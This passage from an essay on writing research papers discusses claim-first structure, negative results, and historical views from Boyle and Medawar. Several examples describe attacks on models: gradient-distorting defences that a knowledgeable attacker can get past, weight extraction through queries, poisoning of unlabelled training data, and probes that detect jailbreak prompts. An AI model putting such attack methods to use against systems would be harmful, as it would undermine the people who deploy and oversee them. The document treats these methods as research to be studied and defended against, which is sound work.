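That last part is a prediction about the reader, whose work the authors haven't examined. The record of failed defences is a good reason to believe it, but people readily accept that most researchers make a mistake while assuming they haven't made it themselves. So the guide explains how a careful researcher gets fooled. Many attacks use a model's gradients, which indicate how to change an input to change the output. Some defences distort the gradients, so the usual attacks fail and the defence looks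 strong. An attacker who knows about the distortion can recover the gradients by sending inputs and watching the outputs, and the defence may then fail. A researcher who has run only the usual attacks can see the gap in their own paper without anyone accusing them.

Carlini and a colleague once tested defences against an attacker who didn't know the defences existed, solely to show that some failed even then. They regret not making that purpose explicit, and ask people not to cite the paper as a reason to test against such a weak attacker.

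This exception applies only to an accusation that follows from the findings, and the findings can still go first. If the probe team suspects that other groups' flattery probes have the same fault as its own, it can open with the failure of its own probe and describe the test so that others can run it. Anyone who reads only the abstract will miss the accusation. Carlini can't say how readers would have reacted to a blunter version, because they never saw one.

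### When readers come from another field

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) includes three pages of background for cryptographers, but it still opens with a claim. The abstract begins with the claim that stealing a neural network is "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise", and the background comes afterwards to support it.

They do this by comparing a network with a cipher. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into a coded one, and a network uses secret weights to turn an input into an output. In both cases an attacker can choose inputs, look at the outputs and try to work out the secret. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist this, while the people who design networks mostly aim for accuracy, so it would be surprising if networks resisted it. The paper then explains where the comparison fails. For example,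 computers store a network's weights as decimal numbers with rounding errors, and much of the attack has to deal with those errors.

For machine learning researchers, the natural opening would have been the result that the attack recovers weights about a million times more precisely than earlier attacks. But cryptographers have no reason to care about that until they accept that the problem belongs to their field. The abstract therefore opens with a different claim, written in cryptographers' vocabulary, and gives the result later.

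Outsiders also can't supply conditions that an abstract leaves out. The abstract reports that the attack needs 100 times fewer queries (inputs sent to the network) than prior work. The paper's results support this for networks with several hidden layers, where the attack needed about 64 times fewer queries in one comparison and 240 times fewer in another. On the two networks with a single hidden layer, it needed two to two and a half times more queries than the earlier attack, though it was far more precise. A cryptographer reading the abstract probably wouldn't guess that the saving depends on depth, though a specialist might.

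Carlini adds a related case, in which readers know the field but don't yet accept a premise. In 2020 he wrote a paper about poisoning the unlabelled data that some models learn from, which means planting malicious examples in it. Few people trained on such data then, so he used much of the introduction to argue that they soon would. Security conferences rejected the paper several times because reviewers didn't think the training method worked well enough to be worth attacking. After opinion had changed, the paper was accepted and won an award. An introduction can argue for a premise, but reviewers probably came to accept this one at least as much because time had passed.

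### Can a negative or unfinished result lead with a claim?

A write-up of a negative result may open with the question it tested. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind posted a progress update on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), covering work that it didn't consider a good fit for a paper. An SAE is a second network that re-describes a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues begin their summary with the question of whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests that differ from those in the training data. The next bullet is "Negative result: SAEs underperformed linear probes".

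A linear probe reads the activations directly, without an SAE. The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others. The test prompts included jailbreak wordings held out of training and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe was nearly perfect on all of them. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

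In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda counts negative results and failed replications as new knowledge, though he thinks many reviewers disagree. But a project can also fail because the researchers were incompetent or unlucky, so a negative claim, unlike a positive one, needs evidence that the method had a fair chance. On the DeepMind project, Smith, Nanda and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had seen too little real conversation, so they trained new ones on chat data and adapted the old ones to it. Both helped, but adapting the old ones closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

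They also limit their claim in the summary, stating that SAEs are not useless and mentioning one success. The SAEs had revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting (some ended in brackets, for example), and the team removed these differences before comparing the methods. The team notes that this puts SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on the formatting and done worse on new prompts. The summary would be better if it gave the size of the gap and named the model.

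A negative result can also be the main finding of a conference paper. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported at ICML that simple baselines could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. The abstract states this and adds that SAEs might still be useful for other tasks. The introduction notes that there are "surprisingly few negative results" on the practical use of SAEs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two studies support each other less than studies by unrelated teams would.

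Opening with a claim is harder when the work is unfinished, because there may be no finding yet. An earlier update from Google DeepMind's team, posted in 2024, collects first steps on larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results that didn't meet its bar for a paper. No single claim covers such a collection, so the best opening is probably a list in which each item starts with its own finding. If an item has no finding, the authors can report the state of the evidence. The probe team might write: "We don't yet know whether more training topics fix the probe. Two of our five runs have finished, and they scored 60% and 66% on new topics." That is still a claim, because the other three runs could change the result, and a supervisor can use it to decide whether to wait for them.

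### Knowledge that fits no claim

Researchers also learn things from a project that they can't defend as findings. Nanda's examples include the steps that got a difficult method to work, an idea that a researcher misunderstood for months, advice on choosing settings for anyone who repeats the work, and a hunch about the big picture that the author believes but can't prove. He says this knowledge gets lost because the standard paper format rewards whatever is most rigorous and defensible.

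Some of this can still be stated as a claim. The DeepMind team found that its probes worked most reliably at one layer of the model, and that reading the marker at the end of the user's message worked about as well as scanning the whole prompt. These small findings could save another team days of work, but they don't belong in the opening because they matter only to someone building a similar probe.

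Write-ups of hunches and failures work better in another order. Someone repeating an experiment wants to look up a specific problem, such as a probe that does no better than guessing, so a list of symptoms, each with its cause and fix, is most useful to them. Chronological order makes sense when one repair led to the next problem, since the reader will meet the problems in the same sequence.

Settings and repairs, which only people repeating the work will need, can go in the first appendix, where Nanda likes to put such material. He thinks hardly anyone except "superfans" reads appendices, so a warning that applies to many projects should go in a separate post, where more people may see it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, followed a paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Although such a post can take any form, this one opens with its most important lessons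 and puts the new results underneath. One lesson is that the usual measure of an SAE's quality, how well it reconstructs the original activations, may be a poor guide to whether it helps with real tasks.

### Why Robert Boyle described his failures

The best historical case for a full, sequential account comes from the start of experimental science. Around 1660, Robert Boyle used an air pump, which Robert Hooke had largely built for him, to remove the air from a large glass vessel and observe what happened inside. The pump was expensive, leaked, and was hard to operate. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) traces fewer than ten such pumps in the decade after the invention, so almost nobody could check Boyle's results directly.

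Boyle invited witnesses and named some of them, including the Oxford professors who watched one of the most important trials. He also hoped that readers would repeat the experiments, but seven years later he had heard of only one or two other working pumps. So he wrote in enough detail for readers to picture the scene and feel they had been there, which Shapin calls "virtual witnessing". Boyle apologised for the length but explained that readers might distrust such new results without the details. His first book on the pump describes 43 experiments in sequence and includes trials that failed. According to Shapin, the failures reassured beginners whose own attempts went wrong and convinced readers that Boyle wasn't hiding inconvenient evidence.

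Readers of AI safety research often can't check the results themselves. They may not have the computing power or the model, and the DeepMind team's test set included internal chat data that outsiders can't get. A write-up that reports only successes gives these readers little basis for judging the authors.

But Boyle could have given readers the same details and failures in another order. He left a visible gap on the page between his account of each experiment and his discussion of it, so that people could read either one alone. He also stated his observations with confidence and used words like "perhaps" for his explanations, which is close to what claim-first advisers recommend. The sequence suited a book meant to report observations, because he had no single conclusion that all 43 experiments supported.

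Shapin also gives reasons not to treat a detailed account as complete. No report can include every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so the failures Boyle reported were also a selection. Shapin describes the style as a technique for winning agreement, and it worked partly because readers knew that Boyle, the modest narrator, was the son of an earl. A dishonest author could describe a few harmless failures to look candid. A long, frank-looking chronology is therefore open to the same objection as a polished story, that it persuades too easily.

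### What Medawar wanted instead

The biologist Peter Medawar made the best-known complaint about how papers misrepresent research. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the text of a BBC talk, Medawar (1964) answered yes, because the standard order gives a false picture of how scientists think. He didn't mean that they misreport their facts. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, date the talk to 1963.

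In that order, the results come before any discussion of what they mean, as if the researcher had collected facts without expecting anything and only then considered whether they meant something. Medawar thought nobody works like that. A scientist starts with an expectation, which determines which observations matter and which experiments are worth doing. The expectation comes from a guess, and experiments test what follows from it.

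In this talk, Medawar proposed putting the discussion at the beginning and the facts after it. That is much closer to claim-first structure than to chronology, though people sometimes cite the talk in favour of telling the story as it happened. He also asked scientists to admit that their hypotheses reach them "along uncharted by-ways of thought", which most claim-first guides leave out. An author can include this admission in two or three sentences after the claim.

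His plan works less well for discoveries that nobody was looking for. Carlini's discovery about expired web addresses, for example, began with no hypothesis to put first. If an author adds one afterwards, the paper misrepresents the thinking in a new way.

### A claim-first paper with a public log

A team can try to satisfy Boyle and Medawar by publishing two documents, a claim-first paper and the dated log it kept during the project. Most people read the paper, but someone who doubts a result can check the log for the abandoned runs, the number of comparisons and the date the claim first appeared.

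Few people will open the log, but if one critic finds that the probe team compared 20 topics and mentioned only one, the critic can tell everyone else. Authors who know this could happen have a reason to mention all 20 in the paper. The paper should link each main result to its log entry, since readers are unlikely to search 200 pages of notes for it.

Researchers can leave a bad run out of a log as easily as out of a paper, though software that records every run automatically makes this harder. Some logs also can't be public. A team that tests jailbreaks would be publishing its working attacks, and a company may not want to release internal data. These teams could show the full log to an outside reviewer and publish a shorter version.

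Automatic records also don't include the thinking that Medawar found missing. They show that the probe team ran a test on medical questions on 3 March, but not that someone suggested it after seeing a strange result the day before. To record that, a researcher has to write a line such as "Trying medical questions because the probe did oddly well on one about aspirin" before running the test.
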